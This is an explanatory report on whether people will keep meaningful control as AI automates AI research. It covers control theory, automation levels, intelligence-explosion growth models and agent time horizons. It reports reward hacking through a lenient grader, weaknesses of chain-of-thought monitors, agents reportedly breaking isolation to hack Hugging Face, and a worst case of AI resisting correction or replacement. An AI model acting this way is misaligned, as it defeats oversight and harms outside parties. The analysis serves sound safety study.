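# How Long Humans Will Keep Meaningful Control over the Design of AI Systems

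## What it means for people to control the design of an AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For most of the field's history, people took every step in making a model. Now the companies give much of the work to agents, which are AI models that use tools to do multi-step work with little prompting. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 says that in AI research, agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. The institute says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Whether that amounts to control depends on which decisions go into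 a model, and on what a person needs in order to control a decision rather than just approve it.

### How companies make a frontier model

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new models, from choosing a research direction to releasing the model. A company first decides what its next model should do better, such as long programming tasks or scientific reasoning, and which ideas deserve computing power. Computing power is scarce, so each experiment that runs delays another.

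Researchers then choose the architecture, or layout, of the neural network, including how many adjustable numbers, called parameters, it has and how information passes between its parts. They also choose the data. In pre-training, the network processes trillions of words of text and code and adjusts its parameters to predict what comes next, so what researchers include or filter out shapes what the model knows and how it tends to respond. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or an agent. In some of this training, the model learns to imitate good examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from a program that tests the model's code, from human ratings or from another AI model. Whoever writes the reward signal determines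 what the model learns to aim at, including things that nobody meant to reward.

Engineers run small experiments before each of these choices, because a full training run costs too much to repeat. They then watch the large run for faults. Testers measure what the finished model can do and how it behaves. The company then decides whether to release the model, whether to train a successor, and how much of the successor's design to leave to the model it has just built. The whole sequence of data, code, training runs, reward signals and tests is called the training pipeline.

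In practice, the work is less orderly. The research group Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, following the model of O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs into their parts. Epoch AI decided against sorting the tasks by stage of training, partly because some, such as writing code for experiments, occur at every stage. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop in July 2025, divides the work by job instead. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, and build datasets and simulated environments.

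One anecdote from the workshop suggests that engineering is less safe to delegate than that division makes it look. An employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built alone. Building environments is engineering, but each environment has its own reward signal, so he was also delegating around a thousand small decisions about what future models would learn to pursue.

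### Doing, reviewing and deciding

People can do the work of designing an AI system, review work that others did, or decide what work to do, and they can lose these roles at different times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the order in which this is happening at the company. Once AI-written code is as good as human code, people stop writing code and only review it. If Claude produces code faster than they can review it, review slows everything else down, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Once Claude can run experiments, people still have to decide which ones are worth running. Anthropic thinks people have an advantage, "for now", in choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. People in the field often call this research judgement "research taste".

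Anthropic is describing itself here, and it has a commercial interest in Claude looking capable. The little public information from its main competitor, OpenAI, agrees with its account. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that AI systems there run experiments as directed by humans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar split in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, where people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Those users came from many occupations, so the finding describes how people delegate programming in general and can't establish who designs AI models.

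Reviewing is the easiest of the three roles to keep in name only, because a person can go on approving work after they have stopped reading it. Deciding depends on reviewing. If agents design and run the experiments and write the summaries, a research lead who uses those summaries to pick next quarter's direction is choosing among options the agents have set. Toner and colleagues expect automation to leave fewer outputs that a person can read and less time to read them, under strong competitive pressure to move fast. A company could therefore lose control of its decisions even if everyone's job title stayed the same.

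### Where the idea of meaningful control comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to an article on the law site Just Security, its advocates feared that nobody would be accountable for what such weapons did, that people would off-load moral responsibility for killing, and that the weapons might get out of control on the battlefield. The obvious remedy was to require a human operator somewhere in the chain. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too loose because the operator has seconds to decide, knows only what the system displays, and tends to accept whatever it proposes.

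*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on guidance control, an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper derives two conditions from this idea, tracking and tracing, neither of which requires anyone to operate the system directly. *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates them for AI. Tracking requires the combined system of people and AI to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

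One test of whether a system tracks a reason is whether it would have behaved differently if the reason had been different. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this test to agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They borrow a distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal ones, such as plans, values and professional commitments. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every reason to brake, merge or yield and still ignore its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

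Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, come to the subject from cybernetics, the study of how feedback steers machines and organisms, and from management theory. To be in control, on their definition, is to be able to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to reach them reliably. They derive four requirements:

- Whoever is in control can set goals and can change them later.
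- A control loop works: it senses the situation, decides, intervenes, and senses again.
- The loop has what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter the disturbances that actually occur. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year fails here, however powerful its heater.
- The goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole.

In discussing requisite variety, Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and count only what it will do towards control. So an off switch for a training run doesn't give a company control if the company would never accept the consequences of using it. They also argue that control depends on the level and on the person or group being considered. A company may lose track of how its agents fix bugs and still choose which model to build. Its executives may control that choice when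 its researchers, or the public, do not.

The two accounts differ on whether control requires understanding. Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems at all, provided people reliably get what they care about. A company could then leave the entire design of its next model to AI and still count as in control, as long as the models turned out as it wished. Under the tracing account, the company would not be in control unless some person understood what the system does and might do. Tracing seems the better guide for AI design, because past success is weak evidence about a successor with untested abilities, and telling a good model from one that merely scores well takes some understanding.

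Together, the accounts give a definition that fits a laboratory. People have meaningful control over the design of an AI system when they set the aims, understand enough to judge what is done, and can in practice refuse or reverse it.

### Approving a change without controlling it

Suppose a researcher is responsible for a reinforcement-learning run that teaches a model to fix software bugs, and an agent monitors the run. The agent reports that progress has stalled because the grading program rejects correct fixes over trivial formatting differences, and it proposes a more lenient grader. It attaches a one-paragraph summary, a chart of a short trial in which the average reward climbs again, and two thousand lines of changed code. Eleven similar requests are waiting, idle hardware is expensive, and the chart looks right, so she approves the change.

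Everything in the summary was true, but the lenient grader also accepts fixes that make the tests pass without repairing the bug. Over the following week, the model learns that such fixes are an easier way to earn reward.

The change tracked her proximal reason, which was to get the run moving. It did not track her distal reason, which was to get a model that really repairs software, because the same grader would have gone in even if she had cared nothing about that. Tracing fails too, since neither she nor anyone else had read the grader. Her control loop could not show her whether the fixes were real, because the reward chart climbs either way. She could refuse the change, but she had no time to write a better grader herself, so refusing meant a stalled run. All of this can happen without a deceitful agent, and by the time someone notices the fault, other teams have built on the week's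 saved copies of the model.

The same click could have been an act of control if she had written, before the run began, a set of sham fixes that any grader must reject, if a colleague had read a random sample of the fixes the new grader accepted, and if the team had kept an earlier copy of the model and agreed when to go back to it. Baum and colleagues recommend moving effort in this way, from constant monitoring to planning beforehand and inspection afterwards. They use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of what the supervisor of an automated process does: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn for next time. Of these, people are worst at monitoring over long stretches, and monitoring constantly also defeats the purpose of delegating. Their running example is an agent that handles a professor's mail. Training is a harder case because a mistake there ends up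 inside the model, and that model may be the agent that does the next round of research.

### Recursive self-improvement and the automation levels

The idea that AI might take over its own development is older than the AI industry. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described it in an essay he wrote in 1964 and published in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since design is itself an intellectual activity, and that the better machine could do the same. Toner and colleagues quote his conclusion: "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

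Recursive self-improvement, in today's strict sense, means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, and that the successor can do the same. This requires less than Good's version, because the system must be skilled at AI R&D but may be poor at much else. It also doesn't have to be fast, since a loop without people in it could improve slowly. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) points out that some companies use the term far more loosely, for any contribution of AI to improving a model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Recursive self-improvement in the loose sense is therefore not new. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the strict kind, for which a group of scientists proposed a red line in 2024, had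 not arrived and was not inevitable.

A threshold set at total autonomy can't show how close anyone is to reaching it. To measure that progress, Epoch AI rates each task in AI R&D from 0 to 5, and Anthropic has adopted these ratings as automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Who does the work | Illustration: a training run becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People; AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
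| AL1 | People, with occasional lookups or brainstorming | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 | AI speeds up parts; a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script to plot the logs; the engineer checks it and reads the plots |
| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer names three suspects, an agent tests each, and the engineer picks the cause and the remedy |
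| AL4 | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to find and fix the fault, then approves its repair |
| AL5 | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the run |

At AL4, AI leads the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that uses this scale in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report on it, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

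Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and warns that future systems might make progress in ways that no list of current human tasks includes. The levels are also a limited guide to control because they record only who does the work. When the researcher carelessly approved the lenient grader, the work was clearly at AL4, since a person supervised and approved it, but the researcher controlled very little. An agent that restarts crashed jobs overnight works at AL5, yet it may not reduce anyone's control if people chose the rule it follows and can look up what it did. A rising average level does not by itself mean that people have lost control, but it does mean that their control has to come from something other than doing the work.

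### Adequacy and parity

The levels apply to individual tasks. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes describing a whole field by imagining that either the people or the machines vanished from it. Cotra observes that removing all the people from farming would cut output by 100 percent today, just as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. A field first reaches adequacy when the loss would be less than 100 percent. For AI R&D, this would mean that AI systems could continue the research alone, however slowly and badly.

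Parity comes when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people. The two losses need not add up to 100 percent, because people and machines make each other more productive. For example, a company that would keep 30 percent of its pace without its people and 20 percent without its AIs has passed parity, even though losing the people would still slow it by 70 percent. Cotra's earlier benchmark for full automation was stricter, requiring that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She calls the stage beyond that supremacy, where progress would speed up if the people left, much as a chess computer now plays better without a human partner.

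These milestones measure whether research needs people, and people could in principle stay in charge of research that no longer needs them. But stopping the research becomes harder as AIs pass each milestone. Before adequacy, people can stop it by stopping work, a veto that nobody had to design. After adequacy, a walkout only slows the research, and stopping it requires someone with the authority and the technical means to shut the agents off. Past parity, a company would lose more progress by switching off its AIs than by losing every researcher who objects to them.

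In April 2026, Cotra thought that agents left entirely to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks, but she "wouldn't be totally shocked" to learn that they had already reached adequacy. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to AIs as soon as they could barely manage it, so nobody would be testing whether they could.

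## Theoretical arguments that human control will shrink, and the limits on them

There are two theoretical arguments that people will have a shrinking part in designing AI systems. The first is that competition pushes companies to save time by handing tasks to agents. The tasks still done by people then become the slowest part of the work and the obvious next ones to hand over. The second is that AI improves the software that does AI research, and this feedback might accelerate progress until people can no longer follow it.

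### The human step as a bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours. Agents could do 90 hours of it, and people keep the other ten for choosing the experiment, reading the results and approving what comes next. If the agents work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, so the whole runs 5.3 times faster. The general formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run one after another:

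speed = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. As k grows, s/k approaches zero. A company whose people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace can therefore never become more than ten times faster.

The pressure on the human tenth grows as the agents improve:

| Speed of the agents | Whole project, if people keep 10% | People's share of the elapsed time | Whole project, if people keep 5% | Gain from halving the human part |
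|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.8× | 18% | 1.9× | 5% |
| 10× | 5.3× | 53% | 6.9× | 31% |
| 100× | 9.2× | 92% | 16.8× | 83% |

If agents are only twice as fast as people, handing over half of the remaining human work raises a laboratory's output by 5 percent, and a manager might not bother. If agents are a hundred times as fast, the same decision nearly doubles output, even though the people are no worse at their jobs than before. Competition adds pressure to hand over the work, because a company that keeps its ten hours of human work while a rival cuts them to five falls further behind with every new model. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that whoever automates first stands to gain a decisive advantage, so companies have major incentives to take people out of the loop.

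Human review can also save time by catching mistakes, but this matters less as agents get faster and failed runs take less time to repeat. With agents at ten times human speed, a reviewed project takes 19 hours and an unreviewed attempt takes 9, so skipping review saves time unless more than about half of the unreviewed attempts visibly fail and have to start again. At a hundred times human speed, more than nine in ten would have to fail. But this calculation counts only the failures that somebody notices, so it leaves out the faults that matter most for control. The lenient grader described earlier, for example, made the reward chart climb, so nobody would have repeated that run.

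Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs its human tenth in a fixed proportion to everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this. In his model, agents can do a share α of the research tasks and L human researchers do the rest. However much computing power the agents have, research output can't exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily plentiful work on the automated tasks makes up for scarce work on the human ones. If it can't make up for it at all, σ is 0, and at 90 percent automation the limit is the familiar factor of ten. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research, the limit is a factor of about 370. A company that is short of good judgement might, for instance, run a great many mediocre experiments instead of a few well-chosen ones. That would ease the pressure to remove people, but only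 because their judgement had come to count for less.

### How much there would be to read

Companies could try to speed up human review by hiring more reviewers. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much that would help. He supposes 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or roughly 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand researchers who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about 10⁸ words a day, so the agents write some ten thousand times more than the researchers can read. To cover all of it, the researchers would need summaries that reduce a novel-length report to about ten words. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if the number of agents grows at the same rate, the ratio will reach a million to one by September 2030.

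Lermen takes the speed per agent from a demonstration with Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model, and larger models may well be slower. But even at a tenth of the speed, the agents would write a thousand times more than the readers could read. People may not need to read it all, though. Nobody reads everything that a thousand human researchers type, either, and a random sample works about as well for a large body of work as for a small one. If one experiment in a hundred contains a certain fault, a reviewer who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once, whether the agents ran ten thousand experiments or ten million.

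Sampling fails when the fault is rare. If an agent makes a million changes and one of them corrupts a reward signal, the same 300 checks have a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. To catch such faults, people would need other AI systems to read everything and report what matters, and Lermen doubts that people could rely on those reports. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They work only as long as that reasoning is in readable words, and automated researchers looking for efficiency might adopt methods that do without readable reasoning. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is also still trying to produce a trustworthy automated overseer. Lermen also expects people to stop double-checking after a few rounds in which they find no problems.

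So the two difficulties reinforce each other. Review is the step that most sets a company back against its competitors, and the company can't fix that by adding staff.

### Software that improves its own researchers

The feedback argument has a standard model, which economists have adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 work on research and economic growth. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Then

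growth rate of A ∝ (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers who work side by side duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, twice the effort makes progress 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement is to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate to 2^(−0.5) = 0.71 of its former value, if effort stays the same.

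As long as people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to offset β. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, better software means more research effort, so effort is proportional to A. The formula then becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of the software now doubles the research effort, which multiplies the pace by 1.52, and makes the remaining problems harder, which multiplies it by 0.71. The product is 1.07, so each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the one before. Doublings speed up like this whenever λ/β is above 1, because the additional researchers then more than make up for the additional difficulty. The endless series of doublings, including the first, therefore fits into about 15 times the length of the first. At that point A is infinite in the model, but in reality something the model leaves out would stop the growth earlier.

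If β is 0.75 instead, harder problems multiply the pace by 0.59, the product falls to 0.90, and each doubling takes about 11 percent longer than the last. Progress continues forever but keeps slowing down.

| Total improvement in the software | Time needed, λ/β = 1.2 | Time needed, λ/β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1 | 1 |
| 8× | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| about 1,000× | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| unlimited | 14.9 | never |

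*(Time in multiples of the first doubling.)*

The literature focuses heavily on whether the ratio exceeds 1, which determines the long-run outcome but makes little difference in the short run. An eightfold improvement takes 2.8 units of time in one case and 3.3 in the other, so a company could go through several generations of models before it could tell from its own records which case it was in.

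The size of the initial jump may matter more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI systems match experts at AI R&D for about what today's systems cost to run, a single developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. With λ = 0.6, a thousand times as much effort makes progress about 63 times as fast. Even with β = 0.75, the software would then double about forty times before progress slowed to its original pace. That figure is not believable, because it assumes that a thousandfold increase in researchers is as useful, in proportion, as a small one. Several of the objections below are to this assumption.

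### Estimates of the feedback

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, full automation would make progress ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that this finding rests on limited data and simplified assumptions. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but also employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

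All of that describes a future in which AI does the whole job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is already. They avoid the title's own term in their technical work because people use it for too many things, and look instead for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that capabilities would speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

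- how much extra research effort improves the software (the return to research, which plays the part of λ/β)
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort
- how much better software adds to a model's capabilities.

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On that scale, the response of capabilities to better software is about 6.5. The remaining quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to make AI R&D at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

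Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Engineers at Anthropic later reported getting about four times as much done with AI as without it, and a factor of four spread over 16 points is 9 percent a point. A gain of 15 percent a point would have required them to get about ten times as much done.

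Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and an engineer's uplift overstates the effect on research as a whole, since labour is only one of its inputs. Both corrections push the estimate further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from marginal to indispensable. If the last eight of those 16 points produced the whole fourfold gain, each was worth 19 percent, and the loop has already passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the return appears to be rising, though they rely on one company's survey of its own staff. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, which measures how much OpenAI uses AI but not how much it gains. In a note published by METR (2026), the nonprofit organisation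 where Cunningham works, two of the paper's authors review the ways an acceleration might end early. They say the evidence for none of them is "overwhelming", and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli gets an explosion in 49 percent of his simulations. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given quantity of computing power yields on those tasks. An explosion requires a return above 1 on each. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error on both. Much of the uncertainty comes from the speed of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by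 a factor of ten.

In his model, people can be a bottleneck and still get left behind, which answers an objection based on Amdahl's law that they can't be both. People never drop out completely. With σ at 0, the speedup is limited to a factor of ten when they do a tenth of the tasks and a factor of a hundred when they do a hundredth. An explosion requires only that their share keep shrinking fast enough, and competition rewards shrinking it.

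### Too few chips

Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who has done much to develop the case for an intelligence explosion, told Transformer that limited computing power was "the strongest objection" to it.

This objection alone can change the answer. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, allow that computing power may contribute about two thirds of research output and labour only one third. If so, the effective return falls by about two thirds, to below 1. In the worked example, λ drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last instead of 7 percent less time. Even the most favourable estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, 1.9, would fall to about 0.6.

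How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers might be able to extrapolate from small tests, or they might still have to try each idea at nearly full scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. When computing power got cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee. By this measure, staff and computing power look like good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 leaves room for an intelligence explosion. But models were also growing, so experiments at the frontier became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count frontier-sized experiments instead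 of raw computing power, the elasticity is about zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's data are not enough to tell which of these is right. They have only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and because they lack figures for research computing, they assume it was always a third of training computing. They warn that if this ratio changed over the years, their frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio also looks doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. This removes most of the statistical support for a strict bottleneck, but it doesn't rule one out.

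Chips could also run short because some improvements pay off only in very large models. A company could discover excellent methods and have to wait for the hardware to use them. Cunningham and colleagues take this seriously, since past progress in algorithms seems to have depended on scale. They also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because their employers were building large models. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might look for other kinds of methods.

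### Experiments that take time

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and a company can't shorten that by assigning more researchers to it. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard model overlooks this. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test each improvement before the next one can build on it. Every AI training run contains sequences like this. Automated researchers would also have to coordinate, because a million of them are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

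Trammell therefore adds to the model the rate at which a field improves its ability to use many researchers at once. If that ability grows as fast as the number of researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows even more slowly, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from automating researchers, because a new copy starts with everything its predecessors knew and needs no training. But he knows of hardly any research on what happens afterwards, so there is little evidence for the forty doublings in the example above.

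Chan and colleagues suggest ways to avoid long training runs, such as repeatedly improving one model through post-training or finding methods that reach the same level with less training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* likewise concludes that fixed computing power and long training runs would slow progress but might not prevent an explosion.

Slow experiments weaken the competition argument in a way these papers don't spell out. If 30 hours of the earlier 100-hour project are experiments that agents can't speed up, people still do 10 hours of work, and agents do the other 60 at ten times human speed. The total is 10 + 30 + 6 = 46 hours, of which people account for 22 percent instead of 53. If people can do their reading while the experiments run, the project takes 36 hours with or without them, so removing them saves no time. A chip shortage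 or a three-month training run gives people time to think without delaying the company. It is unclear how much of the human work fits into such gaps, because some of it, such as approving an experiment's design, has to come before the experiment.

### Scarce good ideas

The model's β already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it assumes that they do so smoothly and that more researchers can always make up for it. Tadepalli illustrates what is wrong with this using Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students does better AI research than Radford. If that is false for students, it may also be false for a million copies of a model with mediocre judgement. (Whether AI can choose good problems is a matter for experiment, and the experiments come later.)

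Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to an orchard robot that quickly picks all the fruit within its reach, without help, and leaves the rest. A company's records would then show a burst of automated progress that levels off. Some gains also have a fixed limit. If code uses half of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast. And if training has two stages that cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves. This is Amdahl's law again, but with a machine as the slow part. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" more where results are easy to verify, as in making models run more efficiently, than in designing new architectures.

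The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that ideas become harder to find and that progress meets bottlenecks of this kind. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, any one component that resists improvement, such as storage or search, could hold back the rest. The usual reply is that each generation of models is more capable and so can find ideas the last one couldn't. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find. Its examples are writing, printing and digital networks, which let more people work in parallel and saved each of them from redoing what others had done.

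The objection from computing power seems the most serious of the three against an explosion, because plausible numbers can put the return well below 1. The scarcity of ideas matters more for control, because people still supply most of the judgement about what to try next, and they keep an influence on research for as long as agents can't find good ideas without them.

### Fast progress and lost control

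The growth model leaves out who chose the goals, whether anyone understood the results, and whether anyone could have refused them. People could therefore still have control when the ratio is above 1, or lose it when the ratio is below 1.

Progress can be fast while people remain in charge. A company whose agents work ten times as fast as people could keep its ten human hours, use them to set goals and check results, and accept running 5.3 times faster instead of ten. Cunningham and colleagues similarly point out that AI may become able to do R&D as well and as cheaply as people without companies replacing anyone. People can also lose control while progress is slowing, since a laboratory whose software improves less each year can still accumulate approvals that nobody has read. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation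 coordinated with one another, obtained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No intelligence explosion was under way at the time, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback was well short of sustaining one.

*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to philosophical critics, distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is far easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety.

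Speed still affects control, mainly by leaving less time for review. Software efficiency now roughly triples in a year, so it improves by about 11 percent during a five-week safety review, and the findings still roughly describe the system in use. At ten times the pace, efficiency nearly triples before the reviewers finish. Chan and colleagues also warn that people who take less part in the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice what has gone wrong, which can happen at any speed. Lermen adds that agents may improve capabilities much faster than methods for controlling models, because programs can score answers in code and mathematics, whereas nobody has a reliable score for honesty.

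Even then, losing control for good would take a further step. Lermen's worst case requires a misaligned system that is capable enough to resist correction and prevent its own replacement, so people could no longer return to an earlier model, retrain or stop. Anthropic writes only that full recursive self-improvement "might increase" the risk of losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that anyone who describes such a process specify how much and at which points people are involved. A researcher who restarts crashed jobs and one who can discard a month of training are both "in the loop", but only the second can reverse what the agents have done.

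## Experiments on whether AI can carry out research that people have specified

Arguments that people will lose control of AI design depend heavily on how much research AI agents can do by themselves. Researchers have mostly measured this on work that people have specified, where a person picks the problem and decides how to score the answer, and the agent tries to get a high score. OpenAI set out to build a "research intern" for this kind of work. In September 2026, it reported in *Research acceleration* that it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

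### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and for their effect on AI R&D. METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve amounts to

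P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

A time horizon of 16 hours describes the difficulty of the work an agent can do, not how long it works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's account of its own progress, blurs this distinction in *Automating AI Research* when he describes the trend as a rise in "the length of time that AI systems can work independently".

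A model's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in the first group could delegate them quite safely.

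Without that knowledge, a 50 percent success rate is a low standard. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours, but its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. The formula gives a 90 percent horizon of about seven minutes from those two figures. So a researcher who gives such a model five-hour tasks has to find out afterwards which half went wrong, and should give it much shorter tasks if they can't check the work.

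### From seven months to four

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizons of frontier models doubled about every seven months. Anthropic now estimates that they double roughly every four months, which means they grow eightfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second.

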